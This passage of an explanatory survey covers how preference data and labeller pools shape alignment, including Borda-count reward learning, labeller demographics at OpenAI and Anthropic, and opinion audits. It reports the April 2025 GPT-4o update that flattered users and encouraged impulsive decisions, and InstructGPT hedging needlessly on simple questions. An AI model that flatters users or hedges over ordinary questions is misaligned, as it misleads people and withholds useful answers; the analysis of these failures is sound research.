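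keeps the expected cost within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best. Almost the same formula covers dividing a budget among $t$ projects, except that the error is then an added amount, and Brustle and colleagues proved that no panel size can guarantee a purely proportional error there. In the budget case, the panel doesn't have to find its own best choice. If it gets only approximately there, the population's result is worse by about the same margin.

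They also showed that fairness carries over from panel to population. An allocation is in the *core* if no group could spend its proportional share of the budget in a way that all its members would prefer. If a large enough random panel picks an allocation in the core for its own members, that allocation is very likely to be close to the core for everyone. All of this assumes that each possible panel is equally likely and that everyone chosen takes part. Brustle and colleagues leave panels with demographic quotas as an open problem.

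### Panels drawn from volunteers

Organisers of real citizens' assemblies can't compel anyone to attend, and typically only 2 to 5% of the people they invite are willing. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, designed a second lottery to undo the skew among those who accept. If person $i$ accepts an invitation with probability $q_i$, the organisers choose her from the volunteers with probability proportional to $1/q_i$. For a panel of $k$ people from a set of volunteers $P$, her chance is

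$$\pi_i = k\,\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_{j \in P} 1/q_j}$$

Users who want frankness volunteered at a rate of 10% and those who want caution at 2%, giving the developer 300 and 140 volunteers respectively, so the denominator is 300 × 10 + 140 × 50 = 10,000. For a panel of 40, each volunteer who wants frankness has a 4% chance of selection and each who wants caution has a 20% chance. She should expect 12 members who want frankness and 28 who want caution, as in a true lottery. Before anyone answered the invitation, every user had the same 0.4% chance of ending up on the panel (10% × 4%, or 2% × 20%). This is the same arithmetic as weighting, but it produces a group of people who can meet and discuss the question.

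Flanigan and colleagues proved that everyone's chance of selection approaches the equal share $k/n$, where $n$ is the population's size, while the panel roughly meets its quotas. Their theorem requires every person's probability of accepting an invitation, $q_i$, to be above zero. It also requires many invitations, so that even the group least likely to accept supplies plenty of volunteers. The organisers must also know the $q_i$, which they have to estimate. Flanigan and colleagues assumed that $q_i$ depends only on a person's recorded characteristics, each of which multiplies it by some factor, and estimated the factors by comparing the volunteers with a general survey of the population.

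They tested the new lottery on Climate Assembly UK, a panel of 110 people. The organisers had invited about 60,000 people, of whom 1,715 volunteered. The lottery gave every group an expected number of seats within one seat of its proportional share. In a simulated population, it also gave individuals nearly equal chances, whereas the organisers' existing method gave some people less than half their fair chance and others about 1.3 times it. The simulation treated the estimated probabilities as the true ones, so it didn't measure the effect of errors in those estimates.

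The main analysis left out how concerned people were about the climate, the characteristic most relevant to a climate assembly. People who were "not at all concerned" deserved 6.5 of the 110 seats, but only four had volunteered, too few for any lottery to fill those seats. If the invitations reached this group in proportion to its size, about 0.1% of its invited members accepted, compared with 2.9% of everyone invited. Flanigan and colleagues say the organisers should have invited far more people.

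If the organisers had not asked about climate concern, they would have missed the problem, just as the developer can miss a skew when she knows only her volunteers' ages.

### Sampling questions as well as people

No labeller sees every possible reply, so developers sample questions as well as people. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models the data as a set of records, each giving one random person's view on one random issue, such as whether the assistant should be frank about a business plan. The developer must then choose a policy that covers every issue, including ones that nobody in the sample considered. Under majority vote, the developer picks the available policy that agrees with the most records.

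How many records she needs depends on how flexible the policies are. Qiu measures flexibility by the *VC dimension*, $d$, which is the largest number of issues on which the available policies can give every combination of yes and no. If each policy is frank when the stakes are below some level and cautious above it, $d$ is 1, because none of them can be cautious on a low-stakes issue and frank on a higher-stakes one. If she can set frankness separately for 1,000 topics, $d$ is 1,000. With

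$$|S| \geq \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\, d\left(\log d + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

records, where $c$ is a constant, majority vote has at least a $1-\delta$ chance of choosing a policy within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. The population can be infinite. A more flexible policy needs more records because it can fit the accidental views of the few people whom she asked about each topic.

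The records have to be independent. If 40 labellers each answer 2,500 questions, the developer has 100,000 records but still only 40 people's views. If the labellers volunteered, more records only improve the estimate of what volunteers want. Qiu also scores a policy by how often it gives people the answer they prefer, so a strong preference counts no more than a mild one.

When an issue has three or more possible answers, a difficulty like the one in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting remains even with unlimited random data. Qiu proved that, if all combinations of rankings are possible, no method can be nearly certain to do all three of these things: respect unanimous preferences, rank two answers without regard to what people think of a third, and definitely rank any two answers on which the population is not evenly split.

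### A perfect sample and the wrong choice

Suppose each of the 3,000 users who want frankness would gain 5 units of utility from getting it, while each of the 7,000 who want caution would gain 1. Frankness is the utilitarian choice because its total gain is 15,000, compared with 7,000 for caution, but caution is the majority choice. If every labeller picks the reply she prefers, a perfectly representative sample will show 30% for frankness and 70% for caution, just as it would if every user gained 1.

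In this case the volunteers do better because the two groups' participation rates, 10% and 2%, happen to be in the same proportion as their gains. A headcount of the volunteers therefore gives the same ratio as the utilitarian totals. If the developer corrected the skew, she would switch from the utilitarian choice to the majority one. People who care more may well volunteer more often, but so may people with time to spare, and her data don't show which kind of people volunteered.

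### Reward learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on mixed labellers ranks replies by their Borda count, which here is the average share of comparisons a reply wins against the others. This gives the same order as awarding points for places in a ranking, so reward learning doesn't follow majority rule when there are more than two replies.

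The reason lies in how training fits the scores. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labellers who choose reply $a$ over reply $b$, and let $r$ be the fitted scores. If developers compare all pairs equally often and have unlimited data, the best fit makes each reply's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Both sums count a reply's comparison with itself as half a win. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every reply, so a reply with more wins has a higher score.

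Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Training on customers' comparisons of answers makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most customers but badly hurts those who need the money. Recruiting more poor students as labellers would help, but if they are a minority of all applicants, a representative pool could still produce the same result.

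If labellers could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average utility of each reply. In the developer's case, the averages are 1.5 for frankness and 0.7 for caution. Comparisons can also produce the utilitarian ranking in some circumstances, as the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* explains, but the developer can't rely on those circumstances holding.

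Labellers can also gain by lying. In the earlier example with four versions of the assistant, the balanced one won the Borda count by 17 points to 14, although three of the five voters ranked the frank one first. If those three had falsely ranked the formal assistant second and the balanced one last, the balanced one would have fallen to 11 points and the frank one would have won with 14.

The result also depends on which replies developers show to labellers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that this is true of DPO, which also follows the Borda count. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user disagree about two replies, and a third reply makes up 2% of what labellers see. Raising its share to 4% changes which of the first two ranks higher, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

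Another example from Shirali and colleagues has three equally common types of people. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but the Borda count puts medium first. They found that the two rules also disagreed on a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda count favoured the third of the four answers, while average reward favoured the fourth. Shirali and colleagues had to estimate those rewards from how often each political group gave each answer, so the example shows only that the two rules can disagree on realistic data.

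### How much the wrong rule can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility such rules can lose. They drop the distance model and allow any utilities between 0 and 1. Each labeller chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with her utilities multiplied by a number $\beta$ in place of the scores. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably people choose the option they prefer. Distortion is now the average utility of the best policy divided by that of the trained policy, again in the worst case.

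To fit this model, rescale the gains of 5 and 1 to 1 and 0.2.

| $\beta$ | Share of comparisons won by the frank reply | Assistant chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | Frank |
| 2.5 | 54% | Frank |
| 5 | 49% | Cautious |
| 10 | 38% | Cautious |
| No errors at all | 30% | Cautious |

Labellers' mistakes provide some information about how strong their preferences are. A user who only slightly prefers caution often picks the frank reply, while one who strongly prefers frankness rarely picks the cautious one. If $\beta$ is below about 4.5, this difference in error rates is enough for frankness to win. At $\beta = 5$, caution wins narrowly, and users get less than half the average gain possible.

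Gölz and colleagues state most of their bounds in terms of

$$L = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 5$, $L$ is about 2.53 and $L^2$ about 6.42.

| Method | Distortion if training can change the model freely | Distortion if the model must stay near its starting version |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per labeller | At least $L$ | At least $L$ |
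| Nash learning | $L$ | $L$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At most $L^2$, and at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

No method can beat $L$ because different populations can produce identical data. For example, with $\beta = 5$, suppose 2.5% of people value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few strong preferences then balance the many weak ones, and every reply wins half of its comparisons. The special reply has 2.53 times the average utility of any other, but it can't be identified from the data.

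RLHF can do much worse when developers keep the model close to its starting version, as they usually do. In an example adapted from Gölz and colleagues, 3% of people value reply B at 1 and replies A and C at 0. The other 97% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. With $\beta = 5$, B beats C in 3.6% of comparisons and A beats C in 3.2%. If labellers see C about 150 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C determine the scores, and B scores higher than A even though A would beat B 71% of the time. The starting model almost never produces C, and training can't move it far enough to change that. Training therefore moves the model towards B, whose average utility is about a sixth of A's.

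*Nash learning* avoids this by training the model so that labellers would prefer its replies at least half the time, on average, to those of any other model within the same limit. A model that mostly gave reply B would fail this test, because one that mostly gave A would beat it. But Nash learning would still favour the cautious reply in the developer's example at $\beta = 5$, since it wins 51% of comparisons. Its advantage is a better worst case, but Gölz and colleagues don't measure how often real preferences come close to that case.

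The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' comparisons. The top-ranked model may have a much lower average utility than the best model. Gölz and colleagues also found that some ways of pairing options can make this shortfall unlimited, which worries them because the leaderboard deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

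### Keeping track of who answered

Shirali and colleagues proved that nobody can learn average reward from anonymous comparisons, but a developer can do better if she records which answers came from the same person. Suppose she asks each labeller twice to choose between frankness and caution, and each answer is independent, with $\beta = 5$. Only about 1% of those who want frankness would give two different answers, compared with 39% of those who want caution, which would be evidence that the cautious group's preference is mild. Shirali and colleagues use such paired answers to derive an approximate correction to DPO. However, a method like DPO can get exactly the right answer only if every type of user judges every pair and the developer discards the comparisons on which the types disagree. They conclude that developers who want to use those comparisons too should train separate reward models,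 at greater cost.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's preferences are already known and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of a reply. Adding up everyone's weights then gives the preferences that a utilitarian model should follow, and the developer can also limit how much any person or group loses. The weights are hard to learn because people can waver over a comparison and still care about it.

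They also studied *random dictatorship*, which draws one person at random and follows her preferences. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, because a person's answer matters only if she is drawn, and then she wants the rule to follow her real preferences. A single model can imitate the rule by giving frank replies 30% of the time. The average gain would be 0.94 per user, better than the 0.7 from always being cautious but well below the 1.5 from always being frank.

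### Repeated retraining

These results describe a single round of training, but people publish the replies they like, and later models learn from them. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop. The model's owner selects some of its outputs, trains the next version on them and releases it. The public then shares or upvotes some of the new version's outputs, and those join the data for the next round. Each selection follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so the owner and the public are more likely to select outputs they prefer but can still select others.

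Small advantages accumulate. Suppose the owner picks one of two random outputs at a time and chooses a frank reply over a cautious one 73% of the time. If $p$ is the share of frank replies, the next share is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p) \times 0.73$$

Starting from 30%, it rises to 40%, 51% and 62% in three rounds.

Falahati and colleagues prove that the eventual outcome depends on which outputs the owner and the public each like best. If they have the same favourites, all other outputs disappear. If the owner likes frank and balanced replies best and the public likes balanced and cautious ones best, only balanced replies remain. If they have no favourites in common, the model ends up producing whichever of the owner's favourites the public likes most.

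When the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can do all three of the following: keep both favourites among the model's outputs, give the two sides equal influence, and reach an outcome that doesn't depend on the starting model. The proofs assume that tastes never change, that each new model reproduces its training data exactly, and that selected outputs eventually far outnumber the original human data. The owner's advantage is also partly built into the setup, because its selection determines the next model directly, while the public's choices only enter the dataset from which the owner later selects.

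The model treats the public as one curator with one set of tastes, but the users who upvote replies are volunteers. Suppose the owner has no preference and trains on whatever users upvote. If the voters resemble the developer's 440 volunteers and choose the frank reply 68% of the time, the share of frank replies rises from 30% to 55% in three rounds. If all 10,000 users voted, the share would instead fall to 10%.

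## Who labels training data, and whose opinions the resulting models share

Developers don't always say much about their labellers, but OpenAI and Anthropic described theirs in detail in 2022. Each company relied mainly on a few dozen paid workers, and neither chose them to resemble the public.

### InstructGPT's labellers

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors. The company found them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's replies, four to nine at a time. Ranking nine replies gives 36 comparisons, so a small team could produce a very large dataset.

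Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Casper and colleagues later put the share of Filipinos and Bangladeshis at roughly half, but the survey's 44% is about eight people. If there were 40 contractors in all, more than half didn't answer, and the true share could be anything from 20% to 75%.

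OpenAI wanted labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, so it screened candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or political passages, and ranked replies by quality, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also replied to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. Because OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic background, it also asked candidates to list the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers then chose labellers by judgment, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own answers and a grade of 6 out of 7.

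The labellers they hired agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so this is well above chance, but it could come from very different pools. Perhaps all the labellers had the same preference in every comparison and each made a mistake 16% of the time. Two of them would then agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

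$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

Or perhaps nobody made mistakes, and the labellers were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, which gives $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.5 \approx 0.73$. Averaging the answers recovers what everyone wants in the first pool, but in the second, more than half the comparisons have no majority, and a single set of scores hides the disagreement. Asking several people the same question more than once would help tell these cases apart, but to save money OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

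OpenAI also tested whether people who hadn't supplied InstructGPT's training data liked its answers. It hired a second group of labellers through the same two companies, without screening them, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the first group did, so there is no sign that screening made the first group more uniform. OpenAI also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

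These results suggest that the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of forty individuals. They are much weaker evidence about the public, because the second group came from the same companies and the test couldn't reveal a difference between freelancers and everyone else. InstructGPT was also far better than GPT-3 at following instructions, and people with very different values might prefer it for that reason. Ouyang and colleagues call the test preliminary and say that more work is needed on broader groups and on questions that divide people.

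### Screening for agreement

A developer who tests candidate labellers for agreement with the researchers gets something like a pool of endorsers, because in both cases she selects people who accept something she already accepts.

Endorsers need to agree only about how to combine preferences, so they can still prefer different assistants. The 300 endorsers among the developer's users, for example, split 180 to 120 between the frank assistant and the cautious one. OpenAI's labellers had to agree with the researchers about particular replies, though they needed no opinion about aggregation rules. Screening labellers this way selects directly on the preferences the developer is trying to measure, so it can skew a pool more than recruiting endorsers does.

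Suppose the developer prefers frank replies. She gives each candidate 20 comparisons, six of which set a frank reply against a cautious one, and hires anyone who agrees with her on at least 15. Candidates who prefer frankness agree with her 85% of the time on every comparison. Those who prefer caution agree with her 85% of the time on the other 14 comparisons but only 15% of the time on those six. About 93% of the first group pass, compared with 14% of the second. If 30% of candidates prefer frankness, about 75% of the people she hires will prefer it, although she may have thought she was testing for care and good sense.

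Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect in OpenAI's screening, but its size depends on how many of the test questions involved contested values. If none of the questions had required a choice between frankness and caution, both groups would have passed at the same rate.

OpenAI asked its labellers to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, so in a sense they had to defer to that person. Because the writer was usually a customer outside the pool, the question had a definite answer, and the labellers avoided the circularity that arises when endorsers defer to one another. They could still only guess at the answer, because they didn't know how the customer would use the reply.

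Labellers' choices also depended on their instructions. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same labeller could therefore favour different replies in the two stages, even if her own opinions stayed the same. InstructGPT sometimes hedged over simple questions. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, for example, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. Such instructions could make an assistant cautious even if its labellers preferred frank answers.

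Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had used the preferences of their labellers, of themselves (because they wrote the instructions) and of the customers who supplied prompts. Most of those customers had come from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim that any of these groups was the right one to use. This is consistent with Coyne's view of the labellers as extensions of the designers.

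### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic selected its labellers without testing whether they agreed with its researchers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the researchers invited workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to talk with a model and pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these people's conversations and kept working with those who wrote well and raised varied topics, on the theory that they would also be better judges. The researchers largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

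When a few people do most of the work, the pool is smaller than its headcount suggests. If worker $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the labels, the pool averages out individual tastes about as well as

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

people who contribute equally. Suppose 20 workers supplied 4% of the labels each and another 100 supplied 0.2% each. Those 120 people would be equivalent to about 31 equal contributors.

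Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. This could be because the workers' individual mistakes partly cancelled out in training, but the comparison used only about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspect were unusual.

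They also had workers review each other's conversations and found that agreement was a bad guide to quality. People who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between replies was harder. This supports the earlier worry about removing inconsistent annotators, since a company that hired or fired people based on agreement would tend to lose those who asked the hardest questions.

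Choosing labellers by their writing also affects who is in the pool. Anthropic gave its most important tasks to about 30 regular workers, while a larger group mainly tried to provoke harmful replies.

| | InstructGPT (19 answered) | Anthropic, regular workers (28 answered) | Anthropic, other workers (115 answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or over | 5% | 0% | 16% |
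| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

The regular workers were younger and better educated than the rest, and none was over 54. All the Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States. Anthropic had tried recruiting workers in other countries but stopped because their conversations seemed worse, though Bai and colleagues judged this from spot checks, not a systematic study.

Other early projects had similar limitations. *LaMDA* (2022), on a dialogue model from Google, reports that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among its raters and that the raters might not reflect the model's users. The labellers for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) varied in age and nationality but were more likely to be White and American.

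### AI feedback and written principles

Less is public about who labels data for current models. In *Preference Data*, Lambert calls the collection of human preferences one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent datasets of this kind come from NVIDIA.

Part of the reason is commercial. Developers often buy comparisons from specialist companies that organise the labellers, and the default contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the data. A small contract costs around half a million dollars and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer agrees on detailed instructions with the seller but may know little about the people who follow them.

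Many teams avoid this expense by using *AI feedback*, in which a language model, rather than a person, compares the replies. Lambert expects its share to grow, but the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, and people also write prompts and work on tasks that are difficult for the best models.

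A developer who uses a model instead of people to label replies still depends on human preferences. The model learned from human writing, and often from earlier labellers, and someone has to specify what it should look for. If the developer asks it to pick the reply "a wise adviser would give", whether it favours frankness or caution will depend on what it learned to treat as wise. However many verdicts it gives, they are more like the answers of one labeller than those of many.

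Some companies write down the principles their models should follow. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists agreement with it among the things the company considers when deciding what to reward in training, along with correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. People can debate a published principle, but it is difficult to debate the unstated tastes of forty contractors. Written principles still raise the question of who has the standing to write them, because even a perfectly representative pool of labellers would be applying rules that someone else had chosen.

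Principles also need interpreting. A rule that an assistant should be honest and kind doesn't settle how it should tell a man that his business plan will fail. For such judgments, OpenAI relies partly on testers it calls "experienced model designers who've internalized the Model Spec". They are closer to endorsers than InstructGPT's labellers were, because accepting the company's principles is part of what qualifies them.

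### Users who rate replies

Users can also label replies, by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two replies that an application occasionally shows them. Unlike hired labellers, users know what they meant to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) argues that OpenAI's feedback became much more diverse once users in 193 countries could provide it.

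A diverse pool can still be badly skewed, because users decide whether to rate anything and which replies to rate. Suppose that half of all replies please the people who get them, and that users rate 1.2% of the replies that please them and 0.8% of the others. Then 60% of the ratings are positive. By the formula for effective sample size, the ratings are worth

$$\frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.5}\left(\frac{1\%}{0.4\%}\right)^2 = 25$$

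replies chosen at random, however many ratings the company collects.

Users also have little reason to answer carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to identify the careless ones by showing each user replies from two different models, A and B. If the whole population prefers A's reply a share $\mu$ of the time, they assume that user $j$ picks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

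where $\eta_j$ measures how attentive she is, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who chooses A as often as the population does. They estimate $\eta_j$ from each user's choices and train only on the more attentive users' answers, which improved the trained models in their experiments.

However, the formula cannot represent an attentive user who disagrees with the majority. Suppose A is the cautious assistant and B the frank one, so $\mu$ is 0.7. A user who wants frankness and always chooses B picks A less often than someone who clicks at random. The closest fit the formula allows for this user is $\eta_j = 0$, so the filter would discard all 3,000 users who want frankness and keep all 7,000 who want caution.

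Cai and Li have in mind a comparison between a stronger model and a weaker one, where someone who often prefers the weaker model's replies may well be careless. But they also suggest that a company could estimate $\mu$ from a few dozen comparisons judged by engineers or language experts. Users would then count as attentive if they shared the experts' preference for one model, which is similar to OpenAI's test for its contractors.

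### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, published on 2 May, explained the role of user ratings.

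The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. User feedback, it wrote, "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift we saw". The ratings were therefore probably one cause among several, and neither account reports an experiment that separated their effect from that of the other changes.

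OpenAI also doesn't claim that people who rate replies want different things from people who don't, so the episode is weak evidence about self-selection. Before the release, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged this partly from usage patterns, which include people who never rate replies. If it assigned users to the trial at random, as companies normally do in such tests, the update probably didn't appeal only to volunteers.

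A likelier explanation is that people can enjoy a reply without wanting an assistant that always replies that way. A man who is pleased to hear that his business plan is brilliant may give the reply a thumbs-up, and regret hearing it only later, after he has borrowed the money. A company could have this problem even if it collected ratings from a perfectly representative group of users.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though the company hadn't specifically asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were right by OpenAI's own standard, since its Model Spec discourages flattery. OpenAI added that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly, so it was treating ratings as evidence rather than giving users the authority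 to decide.

In its first account, OpenAI also said that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and promised to let people choose among several. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models should learn what each user prefers. Developers would then not have to choose one level of frankness for everyone. But a model that learns from one person's ratings can learn to flatter that person. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can lead to manipulation and proposes safety limits that apply to all users.

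### Comparing models with opinion polls

Researchers who can't study a company's labellers can still compare its models' answers with the public's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of Americans as a whole and of 60 groups within the population.

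Their score takes the order of the answers into account. Let $W$ be the smallest average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other. With $N$ possible answers, the score for a question is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Suppose that, on a four-point scale, 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". To match the public, a model that always says "a great deal" would have to move 30% of its answers one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, so $W = 1$ and its score is 0.67. A model that picks answers at random, giving each a 25% chance, scores 0.83, which is higher than the score of the model that always gives the public's most common answer.

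All 60 groups were closer to the national average than any of the models. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback, but it matched the public less closely than davinci, a *base model* trained only on internet text.

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
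|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Santurkar and colleagues conclude that human feedback moved OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table supports this only in relative terms, because text-davinci-003 matched both liberals and conservatives less well than davinci did, with a larger drop for conservatives.

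Much of the general decline probably comes from the later model's certainty. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99%. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, although real groups of voters are rarely so united. Its answers were close to those of liberals and moderates when Santurkar and colleagues compared them with each group's most common answers. Telling the models to answer as a member of a given group usually improved the match a little but did not remove the gaps between groups. The models weren't consistently liberal, and text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion.

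### Why an audit can't identify the cause

Some of these results fit what OpenAI reported about its labellers. Most of InstructGPT's labellers had degrees, and the models trained on feedback were closest to educated people. None of the labellers who answered the survey was 65 or over, and Americans of that age were among the groups that the models matched worst. But the base models, which weren't trained on labellers' preferences, also matched them badly. At least part of that gap must therefore come from something else, most likely the internet text used to train the models.

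Other results fit less well. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were relatively far from the views of American Muslims, yet 22% of the labellers in the survey came from Bangladesh, where most people are Muslim. Those labellers may not have been religious, or may have had little in common with American Muslims. AI21's feedback-trained model had roughly the same pattern of opinions as the base models, so human feedback doesn't always cause the shift seen at OpenAI. Casper and colleagues say the cause of that shift remains unclear. Santurkar and colleagues warn against inferring who a model's labellers were from its opinions, because the people and data behind OpenAI's commercial models aren't public.

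Comparing a model before and after feedback training helps to rule out internet text as the only cause of a change, but the labellers, their instructions, the choice of prompts and the training method all remain possible causes. For example, the same labellers could have produced a different model if they had not been instructed to reward humility.

The training method alone could make a model nearly certain. Suppose a perfectly representative pool prefers reply A to reply B by 60% to 40%, and the starting model gives each reply half the time. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty gives the two replies in the ratio

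$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\lambda} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

InstructGPT used a penalty strength of 0.02, which makes the exponent 50 and A's share more than 99.99%. Even if the pool split 51–49, the model would give A 88% of the time. Training may stop before this point, but it pushes the model towards the reply with the higher score. An auditor who finds 99% approval of a politician therefore can't tell whether nearly all the labellers approved of him or only slightly more than half.

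A model's answers to multiple-choice polls may not reflect how it behaves in conversation. Developers encourage models to avoid taking sides on contested issues, but some models in the audit refused to answer only 1–2% of the time. The polls also covered only Americans, while most of InstructGPT's surveyed labellers had other nationalities.

The nine models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores can't be applied to current systems. Gârbacea still cites the study to argue that preference data come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people, along with later work that found models match opinion in the Global South less closely than opinion in Western countries. This weaker match could also come from the internet text the models were trained on. To isolate the labellers' effect, researchers would have to train the same base model more than once with the same prompts, instructions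 and method, changing only the people who choose between the replies.

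## Surveys of what wider publics prefer

Political polls can show that a model's opinions differ from the public's, but they don't cover what people want from an assistant. Researchers have begun to ask people this directly and to record who gave each answer. Their pools are much larger than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2022.

### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In the UK and the United States, their samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 single-country studies, with quotas that gave every region of the world a similar number of places, because Europeans and North Americans would otherwise have dominated.

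Participants first described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. Each then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community disagree on. In each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly so that people could show how strongly they preferred a reply, though they accept that such scores are harder to compare between people.

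Participants largely agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides.

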